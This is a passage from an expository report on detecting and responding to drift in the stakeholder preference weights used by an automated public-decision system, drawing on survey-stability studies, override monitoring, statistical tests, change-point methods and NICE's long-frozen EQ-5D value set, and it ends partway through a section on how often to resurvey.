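A fifth of answers changed within minutes, which is more than half of the 37% that changed within six months. After two years, the share had risen only to 41%. Brouwer and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that asked people again after about a year and found that 41% and 43% of choices had changed. If priorities were moving steadily, the share of changed answers should keep rising. Because it levels off, most of the changes seem to be noise, or opinions that people form afresh each time they are asked.

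The average weights can shift modestly even when the curve is flat. Brouwer and colleagues tested for such a shift by checking whether separate weights for two surveys fitted the answers better than one shared set, while allowing people to answer more decisively in one survey than in the other. For the 245 people who answered both the original survey and the two-year one, separate weights did not fit significantly better.

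A survey of this size cannot rule out a change large enough to alter a close decision. The paper's coefficients can be turned into weights over the ranges on offer, as in swing weighting. The weight on the water bill rises from about 0.43 in the original survey to 0.53 two years later. In total, about 0.12 of the weight moves, more than twice the invented city's smallest threshold. Part of the difference may reflect who stayed in the survey, since the original figures come from all 1,000 respondents and the later ones from only 245.

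Estimates of what people would pay were less stable, and they depended heavily on who was in the sample. Among the 131 people who took part all three times, the average amount they would pay to cut the environmental risk nationwide fell from 103 Swiss francs a year to 77 after six months, then rose to 87. Over the same six months, the average among all 304 people who answered the second survey rose from 106 to 141.

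The order of the questions affected the answers more than the passage of two years did. In the final survey, Brouwer and colleagues asked half the respondents to name an amount before the choice experiment and half after it. The average was 157 francs among those asked before and 95 among those asked after.

In *Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management*, Phillips, Scarpa and Marsh (2017) designed their study to test whether people learn their preferences when asked repeatedly. According to the discovered preference hypothesis, people have underlying preferences and find them through practice and feedback. If so, their second and third sets of answers should be more alike than their first and second. The rival view is that people construct their preferences when asked, and may construct them differently next time.

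Visitors to New Zealand's Coromandel Peninsula ranked six combinations of erosion protection, headland development and tax three times, at three-month intervals. Of the original 1,059 people, 387 completed all three rounds. Between the first and second rounds, 29% of the options kept the same rank, and between the second and third, 28% did. Random ranking would give 17%. The estimated preferences also differed significantly each time, even after allowing for changes in the amount of noise in the answers.

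Practice therefore brought no visible improvement. Ranking six options identically is a demanding test, and in half of the comparisons an option moved by only one place, but the test was equally strict for every pair of rounds. Phillips and colleagues conclude that either people constructed new preferences or the survey gave them too little to learn from, since nobody saw the consequences of a choice. An operator can easily ask people how confident they are in their answers. People who were confident in the first round gave more stable values later, and Brouwer and colleagues likewise found that confident respondents repeated their choices more often.

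These studies provide almost no evidence about how priorities move over the lifetime of a deployed system. No participant answered again more than two years later, and the two-year evidence comes from the quarter of one Swiss panel who returned. Brouwer and colleagues found that this quarter was not a random sample, since whatever made people more likely to return also went with a lower willingness to pay. Any estimate of how much a population's weights move over five or ten years would therefore be close to a guess.

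### Weights for real public decisions

The kidney and beach studies asked people about decisions they would never have to make. Decision analysts have also gone back to stakeholders in real planning processes and directly measured how they weighted or ranked objectives.

Lienert, Duygan and Zheng (2016), in *Preference stability over time with multiple elicitation methods*, asked participants again for their weights in a Swiss wastewater decision, using two forms of swing weighting. Weights changed over time under both, but less under the standard form, which participants found slightly harder. The two methods also gave significantly different weights. These differences had little effect on the decision. An unconventional decentralised system came first or second among six alternatives in 92% of the elicitation procedures.

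In *Preference change in stakeholder group-decision processes in the public sector*, Kuller, Beutler and Lienert (2023) followed three public decisions through three to five workshops each, held several months apart, and collected 200 questionnaires from 100 stakeholders. Individuals and whole groups often changed how they ranked the objectives, although the objectives near the top were relatively stable. The changes didn't systematically shrink over time, as they would if stakeholders were simply learning. The priorities of people who attended repeatedly became somewhat more alike.

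Neither demographics nor personal experience explained the changes. Kuller and colleagues suggest that repeated work on the problem may have contributed, which is plausible for people who attended several workshops on it. A group's ranking could also have changed because attendance varied between workshops. People completed two questionnaires on average, and each process had at least three workshops, so many people must have missed some.

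The best and worst alternatives stayed the same in all three decisions, as we would expect from the regret calculations if those alternatives had clear margins. This does not show that the top choice would be stable for a city whose leading policies are two points apart.

### When the situation changes

Stated priorities can move quickly when circumstances change, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. *The Changing Acceptance of COVID-19 Vaccination in Different Epidemic Phases in China* reports on 791 people surveyed in March 2020, during the severe phase of the epidemic, and again in November and December, when China had largely contained it. Among those willing to accept a vaccine, the share who wanted it as soon as possible fell from 58.3% to 23.0%. A change this large and one-sided is unlikely to be noise.

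The share of respondents who considered vaccination an effective way to control the disease rose slightly, from 89.5% to 93.1%. But more of them now wanted to wait until they could be sure that a vaccine was safe, which is reasonable when waiting has become less dangerous. They may have valued their health and safety exactly as before. With only two rounds, nobody can tell whether the urgency would have returned with a new outbreak, and an operator would need to know that before treating the later answers as lasting.

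*Differential Effect of Vaccine Effectiveness and Safety on COVID-19 Vaccine Acceptance* is a broader study, with 12,886 participants from six countries in five waves during 2020. Across the countries, a vaccine's effectiveness and safety increasingly influenced whether people would accept it. Effectiveness generally mattered more than safety. Among Americans in November, raising effectiveness from 50% to 95% roughly doubled the odds of acceptance, while cutting the risk of fever from 20% to 5% made no significant difference.

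The influence of the whole profile can grow without the weights changing. People who have spent months reading about vaccines may answer more decisively while making the same trade-off between effectiveness and safety, like the invented resident's neighbour with the doubled coefficients. To find a change in priorities, an analyst has to compare the ratio of the two effects between waves and check that the waves contain similar people.

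### Which answer to follow

Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, neither, or some combination when the person's answers change. Suppose a resident's answers give weights of (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) for equity, autonomy and sustainability in her first session, and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) in her last, when she attends mostly to equity. Policy B scores higher than policy A under her first weights (61.25 to 59.5), but A scores higher under her last weights (70 to 60.5) and under the average of the two.

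If she was tired by the last session and fell back on the one objective she could judge quickly, the city should use her first answers, which she gave while considering all the objectives. If the questions helped her realise that she mainly cares about equity, it should use her last answers. Keswani and colleagues offer both explanations for the participants who relied on fewer features over time. They cite research showing that mental fatigue can affect decisions and that people often start with complicated rules and simplify them as they gain experience.

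Keswani and colleagues suggest that participants who kept using many features and kept changing their answers may not have formed settled preferences yet, in which case the system should wait and ask them about more cases. But these participants may instead believe that a decision about a kidney deserves complicated thought. The system could then follow their current preferences and point out where they have contradicted themselves.

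The choice of technical remedy also depends on why people's answers changed. Giving recent answers more weight is sensible when people have changed their minds for good reasons, but it amplifies the effects of fatigue. Treating inconsistent answers as noise protects against carelessness, but it can also average out a real change of mind.

More choices would help only up to a point. If the city let the resident rest for a week and her weights went back to (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), fatigue would be the likely cause. If they stayed at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), she might have reached a considered view or settled into a convenient shortcut. Both would produce the same choices, but she would stand by her reasons only if she had reached a considered view. Keswani and colleagues therefore argue for collecting reasons along with choices. Their participants didn't describe how they decided until the end of the fifth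 session, so there is no earlier description for comparison.

Random error in individual answers matters less when a system uses one weight vector for a whole population. If such error moves each resident's measured weight on equity by about 0.1, the average across 400 residents moves by only about 0.005. However, averaging does not remove shifts that people share. If a long questionnaire pushes everyone towards the objective that is easiest to judge, the city's average will move too, and the result will look the same as a real change in priorities.

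## Detecting drift and finding its cause

People's answers vary so much from one occasion to the next that a change in survey results doesn't prove that their priorities have changed. An operator can narrow down the explanation in four steps, starting with the cheapest: monitor the records the service already keeps, repeat a small survey, test whether the old weights still predict people's choices, and estimate how much of any change comes from new residents and how much from existing residents changing their minds.

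### Overrides, appeals and complaints

When a service settles individual requests, staff override some of its decisions each month, and residents appeal, ask for exceptions or complain. All of these should become more common if the weights no longer match local priorities. A rise in a single month could be ordinary variation, so the operator needs a way to identify a lasting one.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, does this by adding up small excesses. The operator chooses a baseline (the normal rate), an allowance for harmless variation, and an alarm level. Each month,

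new sum = old sum + this month's rate − baseline − allowance, or zero if the result is negative.

Suppose the invented city normally overrides 5% of decisions. It sets the allowance at 1 point and the alarm at any sum above 4.

| Month | Override rate (%) | Rate minus 6 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 6 |

The alarm comes in month five. A rule that waited for a single month above 9% would have missed the rise altogether.

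The allowance determines which rises in the override rate add to the sum. A steady rate of 6% never increases it, a steady 7% sets off the alarm in the fifth month, and a steady 8% does so in the third. The settings also have to suit the number of cases. If the true override rate stays at 5%, chance alone will set off this alarm about once every two and a half years when the city decides 100 requests a month, and almost never when it decides 500.

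Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, trace statistical change detection to the 1940s and 1950s. They also cite a 2010 study in which Höhle tried CUSUM numerically on Bradley–Terry comparisons, so an operator who collects a steady stream of choices could use CUSUM to chart them as well as overrides.

An alarm shows that the rate of overrides or appeals has risen, but not why. New staff may be more willing to intervene, a software fault may be producing strange decisions, or the city may have made its appeal form easier to find. The mix of requests may also have shifted towards borderline cases, which people dispute more often whatever the weights. Staff can check for a change in their own priorities by deciding a fixed set of archived cases again, without seeing the original outcomes. If they override the same share as before, the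 rise probably comes from the new cases rather than a change in the staff's priorities.

These signals miss people who don't complain. Suppose tenants and owners each receive half of the decisions and dislike 10% of them. Owners appeal 8% of the decisions they dislike, but tenants appeal only 2%. If the share that owners dislike rises to 30%, the city's appeal rate rises by 0.8 percentage points. The same rise among tenants adds only 0.2 points, which the city could easily overlook. Charting each group separately helps, but it still won't reveal growing dissatisfaction in a group that never appeals.

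Overrides also reflect the priorities of staff, who may not share the residents' views. A policy that applies to the whole city, such as policy A, may produce no individual decisions to override. Residents who would now prefer policy B may not know that it was an option. A chart that shows no notable change in overrides is therefore weak evidence that the weights are still right.

### Prediction errors in systems that keep learning

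Some systems predict how much a person will like each option and then receive a rating for the one they chose. Their prediction errors are another cheap signal. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, use such errors in a program that selects among responses from language models. For each user, the program keeps a running average:

new average = 0.3 × old average + 0.7 × latest error.

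If a user's running average error is 0.10 and the next error is 0.40, the average rises to 0.31. The program then gives more weight to more uncertain options. When an error exceeds the running average, the program also lowers its confidence in the features involved in that error, but not in the others. Someone who starts wanting longer answers probably still wants them to be accurate, so discarding everything the program has learned about her would be wasteful.

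Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested this on 1,500 people's ratings of responses from 21 language models, artificially changing some users' preferences. Under moderate drift, a model that stopped learning at deployment scored 0.480, worse than the 0.537 from choosing at random. Their method scored 4 percentage points higher than a program that kept learning but always chose the option with the best predicted rating. When preferences were stable, the two did about equally well.

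This rule is too sensitive for a city to use in deciding when to run a new survey. It lowered the program's confidence in about 40% of interactions, which is harmless when the only result is a little more experimentation but far too often to justify a new survey each time. Because the drift was artificial, it is also unclear how well the method would work with real people, whose answers vary for many other reasons.

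One finding does apply to ordinary records. For three of the features the program had learned well, its errors after a shift were largest among the users who cared most about that feature. An operator could record which objective each override favours. The city would learn more from a rise in overrides that favour sustainability than from a rise in the total number of overrides.

Prediction errors may also come from a fault in the prediction model itself. A reward model is a program trained to predict which response people prefer. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines a failure in which such a model reverses its prediction after a change in wording that affects neither the meaning nor people's preference. A quick test is to reword some of the mispredicted cases without changing their meaning. If the predictions flip, the errors are poor evidence that anyone's priorities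 have changed.

### A small survey that keeps the same questions

If easily collected signals suggest that priorities have changed, or if so much time has passed that a lack of signals is no longer reassuring, the next step is a survey built around anchor questions, which keep the same wording, scales and method in every round. The city can add questions about new concerns such as noise, but these should come after the anchor questions so that they don't affect the answers to them.

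Even small changes in survey procedure can affect the results. *Would a simple attention-reminder in discrete choice experiments affect heuristics* compared choices about livestock market facilities made before and after a reminder to pay attention. The fitted preferences differed slightly, with marginal statistical significance, and a change in random error didn't explain the difference. A city that adds such a reminder to its second wave could mistake the reminder's effect for drift.

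The number of respondents determines how small a shift the survey can detect. Suppose individual residents' weights on sustainability have a standard deviation of 0.20. With n different people in each of two waves, the standard error of the change in the average is

0.20 × √(2/n).

The standard error of the estimated shift is about 0.014 with 400 people per wave and 0.04 with 50. The smallest shift that would displace policy A is 0.044, which is about three standard errors in the larger survey but only one in the smaller. A test at the usual 5% significance level would detect a shift of that size about 88% of the time in the larger survey and 20% of the time in the smaller. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 325 people per wave.

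Detecting a shift is easier than showing that it has passed a threshold. If the larger survey measures a shift of exactly 0.044, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.016 to 0.072. The city can then be fairly sure that the average weight has moved, but it can't tell whether B has overtaken A.

Asking the same people again gives a more precise result, because each person's lasting differences from the average cancel out. If r is the correlation between people's weights in the two waves, the standard error becomes

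0.20 × √(2(1 − r)/n).

If people's answers in the two waves have a correlation of 0.6, asking the same 400 people twice measures the change with a standard error of 0.009. The city would need 1,000 people per wave to match that if it surveyed a new sample each time.

Some of these people won't respond to later surveys. In *Temporal stability of preferences*, Tran, Maris and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in Australia and New Zealand about COVID-19 vaccines in three waves, two to four months apart. By the second wave, 42% of the Australians and 33% of the New Zealanders had dropped out, and by the third, more than half had dropped out in both countries.

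| Design | Standard error | Chance of detecting a shift of 0.044 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 different people in each wave | 0.040 | 20% |
| 400 different people in each wave | 0.014 | 88% |
| The same 400 people twice | 0.009 | Over 99% |
| 400 people, of whom 42% drop out | 0.012 | 96% |

The 234 people who return in the last row still give a more precise estimate than two separate samples of 400. The greater danger is that the people who left changed differently from those who returned. Suppose the returning residents moved 0.02 of their weight to sustainability and those who left moved 0.08. The true average shift is about 0.045, enough to displace policy A, but the survey would measure 0.02. Tran and colleagues tested for this kind of bias and found no sign of it, but in the Swiss wastewater survey, returning was linked to a lower willingness to pay. Each operator has to check for this bias,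 at least by comparing the first-wave answers of people who stayed with those of people who left.

A panel of returning residents also excludes anyone who has moved to the city since it began. A sensible compromise is to survey some of the original respondents again and recruit new people for the rest of the sample. The returning respondents help show whether individuals have changed, and the new recruits show what the current population thinks.

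None of these calculations allow for errors that respondents share, which don't average out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) hypothesizes that stressful working conditions may cause a long-lasting shift, in the same direction, in the judgments of most people who are paid to compare language models' outputs. The paper proposes a way to test this but has no evidence that such a shift has affected any particular model. A city that ran one survey wave in an ordinary month and the next during a heatwave could have a similar problem.

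Errors that only some respondents share make a survey less precise. If the city interviews its 400 residents in groups of 20, and errors within a group have a correlation of 0.05, the sample is as informative as about 205 independent respondents, and the standard error of the change rises from 0.014 to 0.020.

### Do the old weights still predict new choices?

An average can stay the same while people's choices change in other ways, so the operator should also test the old weights against the new answers. The simplest test is to count how many of the new choices the old weights predict correctly. The operator should compare that success rate with the weights' success rate on original survey answers held back from the fitting, because fitted weights miss many choices even on the day of the survey.

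A likelihood-ratio test uses more of the information. The log-likelihood of a model is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that it gave to the answers people actually chose. Values closer to zero are better, and guessing at random scores −693 on 1,000 two-way choices. The analyst fits one model to both waves together, then a separate model to each, and calculates

2 × [(log-likelihood of wave 1 + log-likelihood of wave 2) − log-likelihood of the pooled model].

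Separate models always fit at least as well as a single model, because they have more parameters to adjust. An improvement in fit matters only if it is larger than chance would explain.

Noisier answers can produce the same result as changed weights. Swait and Louviere (1993) pointed out in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models* that the coefficients in this kind of model depend on both what people value and how much random error is in their answers. More error makes all the coefficients smaller.

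Suppose the resident with coefficients of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 for equity, autonomy and sustainability becomes half as decisive, perhaps because she is answering on a noisy bus. Her coefficients fall to 0.025, 0.015 and 0.01. Her chance of choosing policy A over C drops from 70% to 60%, the same drop as if she had stayed as decisive but moved 0.047 of her weight from equity to sustainability. An analyst who looked only at this question could conclude that she now prefers B to A, although her weights are still (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

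An extra anchor question can separate the two explanations by offering her two options, one of which is 10 points better on every objective. Because the weights sum to one, moving weight between objectives can't affect her answer. Under the model, she picks the better option 73% of the time at her original decisiveness and 62% at half of it. Repeating a few questions within the same wave, as Keswani and colleagues did in the kidney study, also measures noise directly, since their participants had little time to change their minds between answers.

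The likelihood-ratio test needs a similar safeguard, a third model that keeps the weights the same in both waves but lets people answer more decisively in one wave than in the other. Suppose the city has 1,000 answers from each wave and gets these results.

| Model | Numbers to estimate | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Same coefficients in both waves | 3 | −1,310 |
| Same weights, different decisiveness | 4 | −1,302 |
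| Separate coefficients | 6 | −1,300 |

The first and last models differ by 10 in log-likelihood, so the test statistic is 20. With three extra numbers to estimate, chance would produce a value above 7.8 only 5% of the time, so something has changed. But the second and last models differ by only 2, which gives a statistic of 4, below the 5% threshold of 6.0 for two extra numbers. A change in decisiveness therefore explains the data about as well as a change in weights, and the city has no good evidence that priorities have changed.

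Some published tests leave out the middle model. Tran and colleagues describe a procedure that compares separate models for each wave with a pooled model that holds both preferences and the amount of noise constant. They would treat a significant result as evidence of unstable preferences, although a change in noise alone could produce it. They add a useful visual check, plotting the coefficients from one wave against those from another. If only the noise has changed, the points lie along a straight line through zero that is steeper or shallower than 45 degrees. A point far from the line suggests that people's priorities have changed for that attribute. By contrast, *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states* lets the amount of noise vary in the restricted model, so its test isolates changes in preferences.

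Converting coefficients into weights that sum to one removes the effect of a change in noise that affects everyone equally, but not one that affects some groups more than others. Suppose tenants have coefficients of (0.06, 0.02, 0.02) and owners have (0.04, 0.04, 0.02). Averaging them gives the city's weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If owners' choices become noisier and their coefficients halve, the averaged coefficients give weights of about (0.53, 0.27, 0.20). Equity, the first weight, appears to have gained support although nobody's priorities have changed. Converting each group's coefficients into weights before averaging avoids this error.

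Noise in people's choices can apparently rise in one group while it falls in another. *Measuring preferences for analgesic treatment for cancer pain* surveyed patients twice, three months apart. A measure of how consistently patients' choices followed the fitted model fell from 2.5 to 0.3 among African-American patients and rose from 0.4 to 2.5 among white patients. The study does not establish whether these differences are statistically significant, so they are more useful as a warning than as an estimate of how much noise usually varies.

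Recording how long people take to answer may help too. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues theoretically that, in its setting, adding response times makes it possible to recover the parameters of people's preferences and adapt to people the model has not seen before. People often answer slowly when they find two options almost equally good, so response times contain information about the strength of a preference that the choice alone does not. But people also answer slowly for unrelated reasons, such as being interrupted.

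An overall test can miss a change in the weight of a single objective. *Stability of preferences in longitudinal stated preference surveys* (2026) compares three waves of a COVID-19 vaccine survey in nine countries. Preferences were largely consistent overall, but the influence of individual attributes changed, and the changes differed between countries. The city should therefore check each weight as well as the whole vector. It should then calculate the regret, because a very large survey can detect shifts too small to matter.

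### When nobody knows the date of the change

Comparing two waves works when the operator has a suspected date for the change. If choices arrive continuously, the change could have happened at any time. Change-point methods search for the date by dividing the record into periods, fitting a model to each and adding a penalty for every extra period. Without the penalty, the best fit would give almost every choice its own set of weights.

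Han and Lee (2024), in *Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates*, developed a version close to what the city needs. In their model, an item's score depends on its measured attributes, each with a weight, and on a remainder specific to the item. The weights and the remainder can both change abruptly. The method located these changes accurately in simulations, and the change dates it found in American professional basketball games matched major events.

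Searching for the date of a change requires stronger evidence than testing a date chosen in advance. If we adapt Han and Lee's penalty to a model with three weights fitted to 2,000 answers, a single change halfway through has to improve the log-likelihood by about 17.6. When the operator names the date in advance, the ordinary likelihood-ratio test requires an improvement of only about 3.9. This is a good reason to write down the dates of likely causes, such as a rent reform or a jump in energy prices, before looking at the data.

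Small changes also take much more data to locate. Li and colleagues study comparisons between items that each have their own score. In their theory, halving the size of a change roughly quadruples the number of comparisons the method needs between one change and the next. Doubling the number of items has about the same effect when every pair is equally likely to be compared. A city that asks residents about dozens of separate projects would therefore do better to model a few shared weights than to track each project's popularity.

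*Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition* (2025) is designed to find long-term changes. It sorts the compared items into groups as it ranks them, and penalises both extra groups and extra changes in the grouping. *ART* (2025) makes fewer assumptions about the data. It scores each observation and ranks the scores. If nothing has changed, every order of the ranks is equally likely.

The same reasoning applies to the city's override rates of 5, 6, 8, 8 and 8%. These figures can be arranged in 20 different orders, and only one of those orders has no decrease. If nothing had changed, the chance of seeing that order would be 5%. The operator doesn't need to know how much override rates normally vary to calculate this, but the result would be misleading if rates rise every spring.

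Some learning systems adapt to drift without trying to identify when it happened. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model which assumes constant preferences treats real change as random error and gives old answers as much influence as new ones. The paper's method for training language models reduces the influence of older comparisons by a fixed proportion for each step back in time. At a discount of 10% a month, a comparison a year older than the newest one counts for 28% as much.

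Son and colleagues tested their method on artificial drift, created for example by switching between two reward models partway through the data. It did much better than standard training, and about equally well when preferences didn't change. But discounting has two drawbacks for an operator. With a steady flow of answers and a 10% monthly discount, the estimate can never be more precise than one from about 19 months of equally weighted data, even if residents' priorities never change. Discounting also doesn't show whether the estimate moved because residents changed their minds, new people arrived or the questions became harder.

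### New residents or changed minds

Once the operator is confident that the average has moved, the last step is to find out how much of the change comes from shifts in the population's makeup. Suppose the city has two groups, one that puts 0.10 of its weight on sustainability and another that puts 0.35. The first group shrinks from 60% of residents to 40%, and both groups raise the weight they put on it by 0.05.

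| | First group | Second group | City average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% at 0.10 | 40% at 0.35 | 0.20 |
| New shares, old weights | 40% at 0.10 | 60% at 0.35 | 0.25 |
| After | 40% at 0.15 | 60% at 0.40 | 0.30 |

The average rises by 0.10. Half of that rise comes from the new shares and half from residents changing their priorities. An analyst who compared only the averages would think residents' priorities had changed twice as much as they had.

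The split is less clear when the groups change their weights by different amounts. If only the second group changes its weight, from 0.35 to 0.45, the city average rises by 0.11. The change in shares alone would have added 0.05, and the change in weights alone would have added 0.04. The remaining 0.02 exists only because the group that changed its weight also grew. A common solution is to divide it equally between the two causes, which attributes 0.06 of the total rise to composition and 0.05 to changed minds.

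The city should take each group's share of the population from a census or housing register if it can, because the people who answer a survey may not be representative. Estimates for each group are also less precise than the city-wide average. If 400 people answer in each wave in proportion to the population, and weights within each group have a standard deviation of 0.20, the change in each group's average weight has a standard error of about 0.02. The survey could then detect a rise of 0.05 but not one of 0.02.

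How much of a change in average weight is attributed to shifting group shares depends on how the analyst defines the groups. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes updating an AI system by asking new participants a small set of the original questions and fitting only their weights. Freedman tested this on invented populations for the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, each with two groups. Between the first two populations, the average weight on equality rises from about −0.83 to 0.30 on a scale that allows negative weights. Changes in group shares account for only about a fifth of this rise if the 16th century's "reformists" and the 20th century's "liberals" count as the same group. If they count as different groups, there is no earlier weight to compare with the liberals', so the rise can't be clearly divided between changes in group shares and changes within groups.

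The same problem is less obvious in real populations. If tenants are younger on average than they were, a difference in priorities between young and old tenants will look like tenants changing their minds. And if a tenant buys a flat and starts to think like other owners, the calculation counts her change of mind as a change in composition.

Returning respondents help because changes in their answers can't come from a change in who was surveyed. Tran and colleagues sorted respondents into three types: those who cared most about waiting time, those who cared most about price, and those who were hesitant about vaccines. People could switch types between waves. In Australia, the estimated probability of staying the same type through all three waves was 0.62, compared with about 0.17 if people had been randomly reassigned each time in proportion to the size of each type. Most people were therefore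 fairly stable, but more than a third switched at least once. Some of the apparent switching may be noise, because each person made only six choices per wave.

Even a confirmed change of mind may be a response to circumstances. Tran and colleagues found that switching was linked to people's socioeconomic status and to their government's COVID-19 policies. To test for this, the city could ask some residents to choose as if energy bills were still at their old level. If the rise in the weight on sustainability disappears, the change in bills probably caused it. Finding out whether the service itself changed residents' minds is harder and requires a comparison with people it doesn't affect.

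## Deciding whether, when and whom to ask again

There are respectable reasons for the city to keep its weights fixed even when residents' priorities have clearly changed.

### For and against a freeze

People make plans around a stable rule, which is a reason to announce revisions well in advance more than a reason to avoid them. If the city's weights favour saving energy, a landlord may pay for insulation that takes ten years to earn back its cost, and an unexpected revision in year five could spoil the investment. If the city announces the revision date years ahead, the landlord has most of the protection that unchanged weights would give.

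Fixed weights also protect a system from passing moods, but they preserve whatever mood prevailed during the original survey. In the Chinese vaccine survey, people's eagerness for prompt vaccination faded within nine months, so weights taken from the first round would soon have been wrong. A better safeguard is to change the weights only when two surveys taken some months apart agree.

A third worry is lobbying. Each revision gives organised groups another chance to influence the wording of the questions, the choice of respondents or the way analysts read the results. Freezing the weights removes that chance but favours the people who benefit from the old weights, and they will lobby to keep the freeze. A random sample of respondents is harder to lobby than a committee.

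Finally, decisions made with the same weights are comparable. If the city rejected a project in 2020 and accepts a similar one in 2026 using the same weights, people can ask what was different about the project. If the weights have changed, they may be the only reason for the different outcome. The city can address this by scoring a set of old decisions with both the old and new weights and publishing the results.

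But freezing the weights can cause losses that keep growing, and the people who bear them may never have had a say. If a tenth of the city's residents leave each year and newcomers replace them, fewer than half of the original residents remain after seven years. Freedman imagines that the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to work on artificial intelligence had succeeded and fitted their system to the values of the time. People today would regard those values as repressive, and a system in wide use would have made them harder to abandon.

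A defender of the freeze can reply that old weights often still pick the best option, as they did in the Swiss planning studies, and that errors in a new survey can push a close decision the wrong way. This is a good reason to calculate the regret before adopting new weights, but a weaker reason not to ask. The city can ask without changing anything, although residents may resent a survey whose results it ignores. Taken together, the arguments for a freeze support rare, announced and carefully checked revisions, and only the cost of a survey could justify never asking again.

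### A freeze that lasted 33 years

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether treatments offer the health service in England value for money. Until August 2026, it relied on answers that members of the British public gave in 1993. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) explains how those answers stayed in use so long and argues for replacing them.

The answers concern the EQ-5D, a questionnaire on which people rate their problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A value set converts the ratings into one number, where 1 is perfect health and 0 is equivalent to being dead. Multiplying that number by years of life gives quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). Dividing a treatment's extra cost by the extra QALYs it provides gives a cost per QALY, which NICE compares with a threshold.

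A value set is therefore a kind of weight vector. Jonker (2024), in *The impact of demographic change on value set validity and obsolescence*, re-analysed the original data from 3,395 people who judged how much shorter a life they would accept to avoid various states of ill health. He estimated that the worst level of pain lowers a person's score by 0.47. The worst level of anxiety or depression lowers it by 0.37, of problems with mobility by 0.34, with self-care by 0.23 and with usual activities by 0.22. Scaled to sum to one, these are weights of about 0.29, 0.23, 0.21, 0.14 and 0.13, in the same order.

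The original questionnaire, from 1990, offered three levels of severity for each problem. A more sensitive version with five levels appeared in 2009, and in 2018 researchers published values for it based on a survey in England. NICE declined to use them because an independent check had raised concerns about the data and the modelling, and it recommended a new study with stricter governance. The old three-level values therefore stayed in use for longer, and analysts converted answers from the five-level questionnaire into them.

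The second attempt succeeded. According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes*, 1,200 members of the public judged different health states in the new study, and a separate team checked the data at several points set in advance. The results were published on 24 March 2026 (Walker, 2026, *New EQ-5D-5L value set for the UK*). NICE held a public consultation from 15 April to 13 May (NICE, 2026). On 27 August, it confirmed that it would adopt the new values for its medicine appraisals and guidelines (Lamb, 2026, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*).

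The ageing of the population did very little to make the old values out of date. People aged 55 or over rose from about 33% of British adults in the 1990s to 40% in 2022, and Jonker found that age and sex did affect how people valued health. But when he reweighted the original answers to match the 2022 population, no value moved by more than 0.01. He describes every change as statistically indistinguishable from zero, though his results appear to show a trivial exception for severe self-care problems in the UK. The calculation assumes that each age group still has the preferences it had in 1993, so it rules out only changes in the population's age and sex mix as a reason for the values to be out of date.

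People may also have changed their minds. *Is There a Shelf Life for EQ-5D Value Sets* (2026) compares valuations of the five-level questionnaire made about a decade apart in China and Singapore. NICE cites it among several studies that found substantial changes over time.

To see what the new values would do, researchers recalculated 39 past decisions about medicines.

| Type of medicine | Median change in QALYs gained | Median change in cost per QALY |
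|---|---|---|
| Cancer | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Other conditions, extends life | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Other conditions, doesn't extend life | −37.0% | +58.8% |

A medicine in the last group that used to cost £20,000 per QALY would now cost about £31,800, which is within the £25,000 to £35,000 threshold range that NICE recently set. But the group contained only 11 results, and most of its medicines provided very small gains, so a modest price cut could offset much of the increase.

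The figures show that the choice between the old and new values has large consequences for some patients. But the 58.8% doesn't measure how far British priorities drifted in 33 years, because the questionnaire, the method of asking and the statistical model all changed along with the public, and the recalculation doesn't separate their effects.

Those consequences attracted the kind of pressure that defenders of a freeze worry about. Medicines that improve quality of life without extending it were the subject of a parliamentary question in April 2026. In *Medical Treatments*, the health minister, Ahmed (2026), replied by pointing to NICE's consultation. The British pharmaceutical industry's trade association, for which Lamb writes, did its own assessment of 71 appraisals and wants additional mitigations if the new values prevent access to medicines. NICE kept the values themselves out of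 this argument by taking them from the survey and consulting only on how to put them into use.

NICE also proposed to apply the new values only to evaluations that started after its manuals changed, and not to reopen old decisions just because the values had changed. That protects patients who rely on existing recommendations, but two similar medicines could receive different decisions because one company applied earlier. Other rules may also depend on the old values. For example, NICE gives extra weight to treatments for severe conditions, and OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* points out that NICE calibrated this extra weight against data from the three-level values. The longer a weight vector stays in place, the more rules are likely to depend on it.

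### How long to wait between surveys

An operator can ask stakeholders again on fixed dates, when a trigger such as an alarm on overrides goes off, or continuously by recruiting a few people every month.

Fixed dates are the easiest to analyse. Suppose each survey costs c, and the city converts regret into money by deciding what a point on its score is worth. Three assumptions give a simple formula:

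1. Each survey returns the weights to their correct values.
2. Priorities then drift at random, with each month's movement independent of the last and as likely to go one way as the other. The expected squared distance from the old weights therefore grows in proportion to time.
3. The loss is proportional to the squared distance, as it is for a system with a smooth range of options or very many separate decisions.

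The expected loss t months after a survey is then at per month, where a measures how quickly drift becomes expensive. Over T months the losses add up to aT²/2. Adding the cost of the survey and dividing by T gives

average monthly cost = c/T + aT/2.

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

T = √(2c/a).

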